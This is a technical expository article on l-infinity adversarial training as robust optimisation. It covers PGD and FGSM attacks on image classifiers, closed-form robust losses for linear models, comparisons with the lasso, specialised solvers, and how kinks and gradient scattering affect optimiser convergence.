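# L-infinity adversarial training as robust optimisation, and how the optimiser affects its convergence

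## What l-infinity adversarial training minimises, and how it is run

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to give the right answer even when someone has made small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. In the l-infinity version, each coordinate of the input (for a picture, one colour value of one pixel) may change by at most a fixed amount ε. Training then replaces the original input with the worst changed version within that limit.

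Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the weakness is severe. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly. When a simple one-step attack shifted the pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 6.4%. Ordinary training lowers the average error on unaltered data, and, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that average does not account for tampering with the inputs. Adversarial training addresses this by changing what training minimises, using a tool from the older field of robust optimisation.

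### Deciding for the worst case

Robust optimisation deals with decisions whose outcome depends on quantities that the decision-maker does not know. One writes down an uncertainty set, meaning all the values that the unknown quantities might take, scores each decision by its worst outcome over that set, and picks the decision with the best score. With z for the decision, u for the unknown quantities and U for the uncertainty set, the problem is

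min over z of [ max over u in U of f(z, u) ].

The robust problem contains no probabilities. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) contrasts this with stochastic optimisation, which starts from a probability distribution for u. Its opening example is an investor who divides money between cash and ten risky assets, using 300 past monthly returns. Minimising the probability of a loss exactly, at eight levels of expected return, took about 5.2 hours of computing, while solving 600 robust versions took under ten minutes. The exact solutions were also fragile. After random changes of up to 2% to the past returns, at least one of the robust approaches beat them every time.

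Guarding against the worst case goes back to Abraham Wald's statistical work of the 1930s and 1940s. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) credits Soyster with the first robust optimisation proper, in 1973. Two cautions from that literature also apply to neural networks: a very large uncertainty set produces decisions too conservative to be useful, and the robust version of an easy problem may be hard.

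### The robust loss

In adversarial training the decision is the choice of weights, and the uncertainty set is the set of allowed changes to the inputs. The problem is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, about 11 million numbers in a small image network. The training set has n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ. CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 coordinates. The loss ℓ is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The attacker adds the perturbation δᵢ to xᵢ. The l-infinity norm ‖δᵢ‖∞ is the absolute value of the largest entry of δᵢ in magnitude, so the condition ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε limits how much each coordinate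 can change but not how many coordinates change. Training minimises the robust loss, which is the average over the n examples of the highest loss the attacker can cause within this limit.

The common setting for images is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the scale, which a person hardly notices. The allowed inputs form a cube around the image (the l-infinity ball). For an image with 3,072 colour values, the corners of that cube are at a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from its centre. Experiments that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead (the l2 version) often use a radius of 0.5 on the same images, so a result for l2 perturbations does not automatically carry over to l-infinity ones. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026)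 describes the l-infinity version as the most used in practice and the less well understood in theory.

The caution about large uncertainty sets applies here. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the pictures apart.

The maximum is inside the sum, so each example has its own worst perturbation, which depends on the current weights. In effect, the training set changes whenever the weights do. Ordinary data augmentation, which trains on randomly shifted or rotated copies, averages over these random changes instead of taking the maximum. Taking the maximum gives a stronger guarantee. If the loss is small at the worst point of the cube, it is small everywhere in the cube, and no allowed attack on that example succeeds, including attacks not yet invented.

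Mądry and colleagues made this formula central to the subject. They wrote it with an expectation over the whole population of images instead of an average over the training set, and called it a saddle-point problem because it combines a maximisation with a minimisation. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the worst δ with θ held fixed, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of finding good weights. Earlier attacks and defences are rough ways of solving one of these two problems.

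### Gradient descent and its variants

The outer problem uses the standard machinery of machine learning. The gradient of a loss, ∇L(θ), lists its slopes with respect to all the weights and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

The step size η is usually called the learning rate. Computing the gradient over all 50,000 images for a single update would be wasteful, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, called a minibatch. The estimate equals the full gradient on average but varies from one minibatch to the next.

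SGD with momentum keeps a running direction m, updates it as m ← βm + g, where g is the latest minibatch gradient, and then moves the weights by −ηm. With the usual β = 0.9, a constant gradient builds m up to ten times the gradient's size, while components that keep changing sign largely cancel. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGD with momentum is still the default optimiser for adversarial training.

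### The attack

The inner problem has a gradient too, taken with respect to the input instead of the weights. Call it g, with one entry per coordinate. For a small change v to the input,

ℓ(θ, x + v, y) ≈ ℓ(θ, x, y) + g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g_d v_d.

Suppose each entry of v may be at most α in size. The limits on the coordinates are independent, so we can maximise each term of the sum separately by setting v_j = α where g_j is positive and v_j = −α where it is negative. The best small step is therefore v = α · sign(g), which raises the loss by about α(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). A coordinate with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, so thousands of tiny contributions can add up to a large increase in the loss.

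The best step depends on the shape of the limit. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) compare the cases in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Under an l2 limit, the best step is the gradient scaled to length α. Under an l1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope. They also note that using the raw gradient is impractical because it is typically too small at the training examples for the attack to make progress.

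Taking one such step of the full size ε gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y)).

FGSM finds the true maximum when the loss is a straight-line function of the input across the whole cube. For a linear classifier it amounts to an exact solution, but the loss of a neural network bends, and the slope at the centre can be a poor guide to the corners. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and measures the slope afresh each time:

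δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε ).

The clip operation limits each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, which moves δ to the nearest point of the cube. The attack increases the loss, but it is called projected gradient descent (PGD) because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. PGD usually starts from a random point in the cube.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Ten steps of the same size later became a common choice. The cube is 16 levels wide. Seven steps can move a coordinate at most 14 levels, while ten can move it 20, so a ten-step attack can reach any corner of the cube from any starting point in it.

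PGD's extra steps matter for training as well as testing. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM perturbations at large ε, the networks fitted the narrow range of inputs that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. At smaller ε, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to work reasonably well.

### One training iteration and its cost

A single iteration of adversarial training runs as follows.

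1. Draw a minibatch, typically of 128 examples.
2. With the weights fixed, run PGD on every example in it and keep the final perturbations.
3. Compute the loss at the attacked inputs, and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants.
4. Pass that gradient to the optimiser, which updates the weights.

The third step needs a justification because the worst perturbation changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies the step, but only under conditions that neural networks do not strictly meet. The rest of the procedure does not depend on which optimiser is used in this step. Yan and colleagues leave the optimiser unspecified in their description of the loop, then use SGD, AdamW and Muon in turn, keeping the attack the same.

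*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a recipe for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. It uses SGD with momentum and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and trains on minibatches of 128 for 110 passes through the data. The step size η starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after 100 passes and again after 105. Training takes about 43,000 weight updates and 430,000 attack steps. The paper also compares the settings in more than twenty earlier papers and finds little agreement, with η ranging from 0.01 to 0.3. It found that a slight change in weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven percentage points. Comparisons between methods from that period are therefore unreliable.

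The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Each PGD step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts T + 1 pairs of passes for an attack of T steps plus the weight update, compared with one pair for ordinary training, so a ten-step attack adds ten pairs per minibatch. Running the trained model takes no extra computation. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), seven-step training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics card of the time. For language models, *FreeLB* (2019) reported that running time increased by an order of magnitude.

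Counting passes probably overstates the slowdown somewhat, because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights. The timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) imply roughly 5.5 seconds for an ordinary pass through the data and 2.6 seconds for each attack step, so ten-step training is about six times as slow as ordinary training, rather than the eleven times that counting passes suggests. More hardware does not remove the delay entirely, because each step starts from the perturbation that the previous one produced, so the steps must run in sequence. *Adversarial Training for Free!* avoids most of the extra computation by taking the input gradient from the same backward pass that gives the weight gradient. It trains on each minibatch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and cuts the number of passes through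 the data to match.

### Convexity, smoothness and kinks

Results about how fast training converges depend on assumptions about the shape of the loss, such as convexity. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. A differentiable convex function never falls below its tangents, and any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum.

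A function is smooth, with constant L, if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. In effect L caps the curvature. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, derive from this what one step of gradient descent achieves:

f(θ − η∇f(θ)) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − ηL/2) ‖∇f(θ)‖².

If η is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero, each step lowers the loss. If f is also convex and η is at most 1/L, then after t steps the loss exceeds its minimum by at most D²/(2ηt), where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones.

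The maximum of smooth functions can have a kink. For example, the larger of w and −w is |w|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. At a kink, a convex function has no gradient, but it has subgradients, which are the slopes of the straight lines that touch the graph there and never rise above it. For |w| at zero, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. Feng and Paudice choose zero, as does the software library PyTorch.

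The subgradient method replaces ∇f by any subgradient g and otherwise works as before. Its guarantee is weaker, and a short calculation shows why. Write θ* for the best weights. One update changes the squared distance to them as follows:

‖θ − ηg − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η⟨g, θ − θ*⟩ + η²‖g‖².

Convexity makes the inner product ⟨g, θ − θ*⟩ at least as large as the loss gap f(θ) − f(θ*). Rearranging, and averaging over T steps with all subgradients no longer than G, gives

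average gap ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

This is the standard argument, and *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Sample Average Approximation* (2026) still builds on it. The last term does not shrink with more steps; only a smaller η reduces it. Near a kink, the subgradient stays large even close to the minimum, so a constant step size keeps overshooting. With the best η for each target gap, halving the gap takes four times as many steps, compared with twice as many for a smooth convex function.

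Neural networks are not convex, and many are not smooth even without adversarial attacks, because their units have kinks. Theory for problems that are both non-convex and non-smooth is more recent. *Convergence of a Stochastic Gradient Method with Momentum for Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization* (Mai and Johansson, 2020) proved a convergence rate for a stochastic subgradient method with momentum on such problems, whereas earlier results required the problem to be either convex or smooth.

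### Four meanings of "sub-optimal"

Writers on adversarial training use "sub-optimal" for four different shortcomings, and the sections that follow keep them apart.

PGD returns a perturbation in the cube, but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss computed in training can be lower than the true robust loss but never higher. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart but had nearly equal losses, which suggests that PGD comes close to the maximum. The restarts could still have missed a rare, much worse perturbation, and the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network on test images fell from 50.0% under seven attack steps to 45.8% under twenty. Pang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 53.58% for one of their models under ten-step PGD with five restarts, and 48.51% under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks,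 so PGD missed a perturbation that fooled the model for about one test image in twenty.

The sub-optimality gap is the robust loss that training reaches minus the lowest robust loss that the same model could attain on the same data. That lowest loss need not be near zero, so a high robust loss is not, on its own, evidence that the optimiser performed poorly. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. They attributed this to a lack of capacity.

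Many theorems about non-convex problems bound only the size of the gradient, because they cannot guarantee a global minimum. If a function is smooth, a small gap between its value and its minimum implies a small gradient. Garrigos and Gower show that ‖∇f‖² is at most 2L times the gap, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Without convexity, a small gradient does not imply a small gap, because the gradient is also zero at saddle points and poor local minima. If the function has kinks, a small gap does not imply a small gradient either. For example, at w = 0.001 the function |w| is within 0.001 of its minimum, but its slope is still 1.

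Finally, the robust loss above is an average over training examples, so an optimiser can lower it while accuracy on attacked test images gets worse. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Yan and colleagues trained an 11-million-weight network with SGD against l-infinity attacks. Between its best checkpoint and its last, accuracy on clean test images rose from 78.60% to 82.37%, but accuracy under l-infinity attack fell from 45.81% to 41.73%.

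## Linear models, where the worst perturbation is known exactly

For a linear model, a short formula gives the worst perturbation, so the inner maximisation takes almost no compute and any remaining slowness comes from the outer minimisation. PGD on a neural network has to search for the worst perturbation and may miss it.

### From the perturbation to the robust loss

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and predicts a class from its sign. The label y is 1 or −1, so the product y w·x is positive when the prediction is right. Logistic regression trains this classifier with the cross-entropy loss ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which falls as y w·x grows.

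The attacker therefore wants to make y w·(x + δ) as small as possible. This quantity is linear in δ with slopes y w_j, so a single signed step of size ε, as in FGSM, is exactly the worst perturbation:

δ = −ε y · sign(w).

It changes y w·x by −ε‖w‖₁, where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Putting this into the loss gives

robust loss = ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

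The formula no longer contains a maximum. The worst perturbation does not depend on x, so the attacker can add one fixed pattern to every example of a class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested this attack on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. They also derived the robust loss but misplaced the label y, so the perturbation lowers the loss for one of the two classes. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) corrected the formula in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*.

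The same calculation works when a different norm of δ is limited to ε. The attacker can then lower the score by at most ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of norm at most 1. The dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm, and the l2 norm is its own dual.

In linear regression, y can be any number and the usual loss is the square of the residual r = y − x·w. A perturbation changes the residual to r − w·δ, and w·δ can take any value from −ε‖w‖₁ to ε‖w‖₁. The attacker does most damage by pushing the residual further from zero, on whichever side it already lies, so the robust loss is

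(|y − x·w| + ε‖w‖₁)².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result for any convex loss. The attacker can move the score anywhere within an interval, and a convex loss is largest at one of the interval's two ends, so checking both ends is enough.

### An example with two coordinates

Take the input x = (1, 0.1) with label y = 1, weights w = (1, 1) and ε = 0.2. The score is 1.1 and the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^−1.1) ≈ 0.287. Both weights are positive, so the worst perturbation is (−0.2, −0.2), which moves the input to (0.8, −0.1). The score falls to 0.7, which matches 1.1 − 0.2 × 2, and the robust loss is ln(1 + e^−0.7) ≈ 0.403.

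The gradient with respect to the weights is −s y (x + δ), where s is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label at the attacked input. Here s = 1/(1 + e^0.7) ≈ 0.332, and the gradient is (−0.265, 0.033), so a gradient descent step raises the first weight and lowers the second. Without the attack, the gradient would be (−0.250, −0.025), and both weights would rise. The second weight falls under attack because the second coordinate is only 0.1, which is less than ε, so the attacker can reverse its sign and make it favour the wrong class.

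Suppose the second weight is zero, so that w = (1, 0) and s ≈ 0.310. Just above zero, the slope of the loss in w₂ is 0.310 × (−0.1 + 0.2) = 0.031. Just below zero, it is 0.310 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.093. The loss rises in both directions, so zero is the best value for w₂. The loss has a kink there, and every number from −0.093 to 0.031 is a subgradient in w₂. A program that defines sign(0) as 0 leaves the second coordinate unperturbed and computes −0.031, so its next update moves w₂ away from the best value.

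### Where the kinks are

The robust loss is still convex, because −y w·x is linear in w, ε‖w‖₁ is convex, and ln(1 + exp(·)) is convex and increasing, which preserves convexity. The loss therefore has no poor local minima. But it has a kink wherever a weight is zero, because |w_j| has one there. The slope jumps by 2εs as w_j passes through zero, so the kinks are sharper for larger ε and for examples that the model gets wrong.

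Perturbations with an l2 limit behave much better. The attacker moves the input straight against the weights, δ = −ε y w/‖w‖₂, and the term in the loss becomes ε‖w‖₂. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that this loss is differentiable everywhere except at the origin, where all the weights are zero at once. For logistic regression their bound on the curvature is

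ε/‖w‖₂ + (‖x‖₂ + ε)²/4.

The first part grows without limit near the origin but stops being a problem once the weights are large. Large weights do not help under l-infinity perturbations, because a single zero weight among hundreds of large ones still produces a kink. A theorem about gradient descent on the l2 loss may therefore fail for the l-infinity loss, even when the model is linear.

With squared loss, the term |y − x·w| adds a kink under either limit wherever the model fits an example exactly, unless all the weights are zero.

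### How the l1 term differs from the lasso

The l1 norm is the penalty in the lasso, a widely used linear regression method that minimises the average squared residual plus λ‖w‖₁ for a chosen λ. The lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty λ|w_j| has slope λ however small w_j is, so a weight moves off zero only if this reduces the average squared residual at a rate greater than λ. A squared penalty has almost no slope near zero, so it shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero.

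Adversarial training puts the l1 norm inside the loss of each example. For logistic regression, the condition for w_j to stay at zero follows from the slopes on either side, as in the example above:

|Σᵢ sᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ| ≤ ε Σᵢ sᵢ.

Dividing both sides by Σᵢ sᵢ makes the left side a weighted average of yᵢxᵢⱼ, in which the examples the model handles worst count most. This average measures how well coordinate j indicates the right label. The model gives the coordinate a non-zero weight only if the average exceeds ε in absolute value, because the attacker can cancel any weaker signal.

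With an l1 penalty outside the logistic loss, the right side of the condition would be the constant nλ. As the model becomes more confident of the right answers, the probabilities sᵢ shrink and so does the data term on the left, while nλ stays the same. Under adversarial training, both sides shrink together. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that l1 weight decay is therefore more pessimistic than adversarial training, because its penalty persists even when the model is confident. In their experiments with neural networks on MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an l1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set.

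Galloway and colleagues object that the penalty fades only when predictions are confident and correct under attack, which a large ε prevents. When the model does badly, the logistic loss is nearly linear, and the inner term acts like an ordinary l1 penalty with λ = ε. They observed this for much of training on the 3s and 7s at ε = 0.25. The condition above supports their objection, since sᵢ stays large for any example that the attacker can still flip. The two positions are compatible because the penalty fades at small ε but persists at large ε.

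Their adversarially trained model was about 96% accurate on clean images and 71% accurate under attack, compared with 1% under attack for the ordinary model of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attack is exact for a linear model, so the gain is not due to a weak test. However, changing a few pixels by a large amount reduced the trained model's accuracy to chance, while a model trained without any defence withstood this attack. Dual norms suggest that this happens because training against l-infinity perturbations limits the sum of the absolute weights but allows a few to be large. An attacker who may alter only a few pixels will choose the ones with large weights.

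For squared loss, multiplying out the square shows the difference from the lasso directly. Averaged over the examples, the robust loss is

average of r² + 2ε‖w‖₁ · (average of |r|) + ε²‖w‖₁².

The middle term is a lasso penalty whose strength is proportional to the size of the residuals. Noisier data produce larger residuals and so a stronger penalty. This fits Ribeiro and colleagues' result that a suitable ε can be chosen without knowing how noisy the data are, whereas the right λ for the lasso depends on the noise. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, adversarial training and the lasso gave almost the same weights as the penalty's strength varied.

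The lasso and adversarial training differ most when a model has more weights than examples and can fit the data exactly. The lasso approaches the exact fit with the smallest l1 norm only as λ goes to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training returns that same fit for every ε up to a positive threshold, if the examples are linearly independent. The adversarial loss has a kink wherever a residual is zero, which keeps the minimiser at the exact fit. In their simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero as ε fell below the threshold.

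Some of this carries over to networks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks trained on an objective closely related to the robust loss. In the limit where the number of examples and the network's width grow while ε shrinks towards zero, training selects among the most accurate classifiers one that minimises the average l1 norm of the input gradient plus a measure of complexity. For a linear model the input gradient is w, so the first term is again ‖w‖₁.

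### When the best model ignores its input

As ε grows, more weights stay at zero. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that, above some value of ε, setting all the weights to zero minimises the robust loss of a linear model with any number of classes K. The model then gives every class the same probability for every input.

Zero weights minimise the worst-case loss once ε is at least the largest absolute value of any coordinate in the training inputs. The attacker can then move every input to the zero vector, where the loss is ln K whatever the weights. No weights can therefore have a worst-case loss below ln K, and zero weights have exactly that loss.

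For two classes, every sᵢ is 1/2 at w = 0, so the condition in the previous part implies that zero weights are optimal exactly when ε is at least the largest absolute coordinate of the average of yᵢxᵢ. If the classes are equally common, this threshold is half the largest difference between their average inputs in any one coordinate. For squared loss, Ribeiro and colleagues give the corresponding threshold as maxⱼ |Σᵢ yᵢxᵢⱼ| / Σᵢ|yᵢ|.

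Liu and colleagues plot this change for a model with one weight and x = 1. At ε = 0.6, the loss has a kink at zero but keeps falling on one side, so training can pass through. At ε = 1.2, the loss rises on both sides, so the kink is the minimum. An optimiser that ends at zero in the second case has solved the problem, and its sub-optimality gap is zero. The theorem assumes a linear model, so a neural network that gives every input the same label may still have failed for other reasons.

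### Turning the logistic problem into a smooth one

Although the problem is convex and has an explicit formula, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) described the optimisation as still quite inefficient and noted the lack of purpose-built solvers. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) introduced two, one for classification and one for regression.

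The method for classification moves the kinks out of the loss and into a constraint. It introduces one extra variable t to stand in for the l1 term, with a fixed scaling constant ρ, and solves

min over w and t of (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + ρt)), subject to ρt ≥ ε‖w‖₁.

The loss increases with t, so the best t is the smallest one allowed, where ρt = ε‖w‖₁. The new problem therefore has the same solution as the old one, but its objective is smooth in w and t together, and the absolute values appear only in the constraint.

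Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step in w and t, then replaces the result with the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. This projection moves every weight towards zero by the same amount ελ, sets to zero any weight that would cross it, and raises t by ρλ. Here λ is the value that makes the constraint hold with equality, and it can be found by sorting the weights by absolute value.

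For example, let ε = 0.2 and ρ = 1, and suppose a gradient step gives w = (1.2, 0.02) and t = 0.1. This point violates the constraint, which requires t to be at least 0.244. Solving for the projection gives λ ≈ 0.135, which moves each weight toward zero by up to about 0.027. The projected point is w ≈ (1.173, 0) with t ≈ 0.235. The second weight is now exactly zero, whereas the subgradient method would have kept stepping back and forth across the kink.

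Smoothness also lets the program choose its step size by testing how far the loss falls, and it gives momentum a provable advantage. On MNIST with ε = 0.01, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the new method needed fewer iterations than gradient descent on the original loss to reach the same gap. The projection adds little computation when each gradient covers the whole dataset, but it can take more computation than the gradient itself when each update uses a single example. The researchers' implementation of the single-example versions slowed down quickly as the problems grew.

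### Regression as repeated ridge regression

The same device does not smooth the squared loss, which also has kinks at zero residuals. The second method uses a different identity. For positive numbers a₀, …, a_p,

(a₀ + … + a_p)² = min over η of [ a₀²/η₀ + … + a_p²/η_p ],

where the η's are positive and add up to 1. The minimum is at η_k = a_k/(a₀ + … + a_p). With the numbers 1 and 3, for instance, the best η's are 1/4 and 3/4, and the right side is 4 + 12 = 16, the square of their sum.

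For each training example, let a₀ be |r| and let the other a's be ε|w_j|. The left side is then the robust loss, and the right side contains only squares of the residual and of the weights. With the η's fixed, the problem in w becomes a weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty on the weights:

min over w of Σᵢ uᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + Σⱼ γⱼ wⱼ².

This problem has no kinks, and solving one system of linear equations gives the answer. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

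1. Solve the ridge regression for w with the current uᵢ and γⱼ.
2. Compute the new residuals and set uᵢ = (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)/|rᵢ| and γⱼ = ε Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)/|wⱼ|.

A small weight gets a large penalty in the next round, which pushes it further towards zero. An example that the model already fits closely gets a large uᵢ, which keeps its residual near zero. A tiny constant in the formulas prevents division by zero. The combined problem in w and the η's is convex, and with that constant the alternation converges to its solution.

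### How much faster

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the regression method with CVXPY, a general package for convex problems, which they ran with both its default solver and the commercial solver MOSEK. The running times in seconds were as follows.

| Number of weights | CVXPY, default | CVXPY with MOSEK | Repeated ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
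| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

On the full dataset of 504 wheat lines with 55,067 genetic markers, the new method finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. Much of the speedup comes from the ridge step, which can solve a system of 504 equations instead of 55,067 because there are fewer examples than weights. The amount of computation CVXPY needs depends on the larger number.

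A comparison with gradient descent shows more about the kinks. Run directly on the closed-form squared loss, gradient descent took 10,000 iterations to reduce the sub-optimality gap to 10⁻⁶. On the same data and with the same minimum, the ridge method, solving each linear system approximately by conjugate gradients, reached 10⁻¹⁰ in 100 iterations, with a similar number of gradient evaluations in each.

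Most of the slowness of gradient descent on this problem came from how it was formulated and solved, since the robust objective did not change. Removing the kinks does not explain the whole speedup, because conjugate gradients are also faster than plain gradient descent on ordinary least squares. The logistic comparison better separates the effect of the formulation from that of the solver, because both methods use gradient steps and differ mainly in formulation. The smooth version needed fewer iterations there too. Both reformulations start from an exact formula for the inner maximum. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adapting the logistic method to deep networks, where no such formula is available.

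## How the inner maximisation changes the loss landscape

For a linear model, the robust loss has a kink wherever a weight is zero, because a tiny change in the weights there can switch which perturbation is worst. A neural network's robust loss has kinks for the same reason, but there is no equally simple rule for where they occur.

### How a switch makes a kink

Suppose a picture of a cat has two damaging perturbations, and we change one weight by a small amount w. With perturbation A, the network classifies the picture as "dog", with a loss of 2.00 − 2w. With perturbation B, it classifies it as "fox", with a loss of 1.99 + w. Each loss is smooth in w, but the robust loss is the larger of the two, so its slope jumps from −2 to 1 where they are equal, at w ≈ 0.003.

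Starting at w = 0 with η = 0.01, gradient descent follows the slope of −2 to w = 0.02. Perturbation B is now the worst, and the robust loss has risen from 2.00 to 2.01. The next two steps follow the slope of 1 back to w = 0, and the cycle repeats. A smaller η makes the cycle smaller but does not end it. Each gradient is correct, but it is computed only for the perturbation that is worst at that point.

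### How far the gradient can jump

Liu and colleagues put a limit on these jumps. They assume that the ordinary loss is well behaved, with three constants:

- Moving the weights changes the loss by at most L_θ times the distance moved.
- Moving the weights changes the weight gradient by at most L_θθ times the distance moved.
- Moving the input changes the weight gradient by at most L_θx times the distance moved.

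Write R for the robust loss. Then for any two settings of the weights,

‖∇R(θ₁) − ∇R(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx.

The proof bounds the difference between the two gradients in two steps. Let x₁ and x₂ be the worst inputs for θ₁ and θ₂. Changing the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ while keeping the input at x₁ changes the gradient by at most L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Changing the input from x₁ to x₂ then adds at most L_θx times the distance between them, which is at most 2ε because both inputs lie in the same ε-ball.

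The first term vanishes as the two settings of the weights approach each other, but the second stays constant. A function with such a constant term is approximately smooth. Liu and colleagues call the effect gradient scattering, because neighbouring points can have quite different gradients. The robust loss itself is still continuous, because it changes by at most L_θ times the distance the weights move.

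The term 2εL_θx can be large even at ε = 8/255, because for l-infinity attacks L_θx is defined using l-infinity distance. Opposite corners of the cube around a CIFAR-10 image are 0.063 apart in that norm and about 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance, so L_θx can be up to 55 times as large as the corresponding Euclidean constant.

Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks even without an attack. Liu and colleagues therefore add two more constants to the bound for these networks. Neither constant depends on ε, so the attack still contributes 2εL_θx.

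The leftover term weakens what theory can promise about SGD. Liu and colleagues take T steps of size 1/(L_θθ√T), with minibatch gradients that are correct on average and have bounded variance. Let g be the length of the full gradient at a step. Over a long enough run, their argument gives

average of (½g² − 2εL_θx g) ≤ 0.

When ε = 0, the average of g² must go to zero, which is the usual guarantee for smooth non-convex problems. When ε > 0, the inequality guarantees only that the gradient falls to order ε, because a gradient whose length stays at 4εL_θx also satisfies it.

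The published theorem bounds the probability that a gradient exceeds γεL_θx by 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), but the last step contains an algebra error, and the inequality above gives only 4/(γ − 2)². With the corrected bound, at most a quarter of the gradients can exceed 6εL_θx, and for γ below 4 the bound is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. The proof also treats the average length of a minibatch gradient as equal to the length of the full gradient, which is an approximation when minibatches are noisy. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the gradients, so it does not prove that they stay large.

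### When the robust loss is smooth

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) argue in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* that the bound does not prove that the robust loss is non-smooth. The bound allows the worst inputs x₁ and x₂ to be anywhere in the ball, but they may be close together when the weights are similar. If the worst input moves by at most C times the distance the weights move, the robust loss is smooth, with smoothness constant L_θθ + C L_θx.

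For a linear model under an l2 limit, C is finite away from the origin. Under an l-infinity limit, the worst perturbation jumps to another corner of the cube when a weight changes sign, and no finite C bounds that jump. Between sign changes the worst perturbation is constant, so the robust loss is as smooth as the ordinary one.

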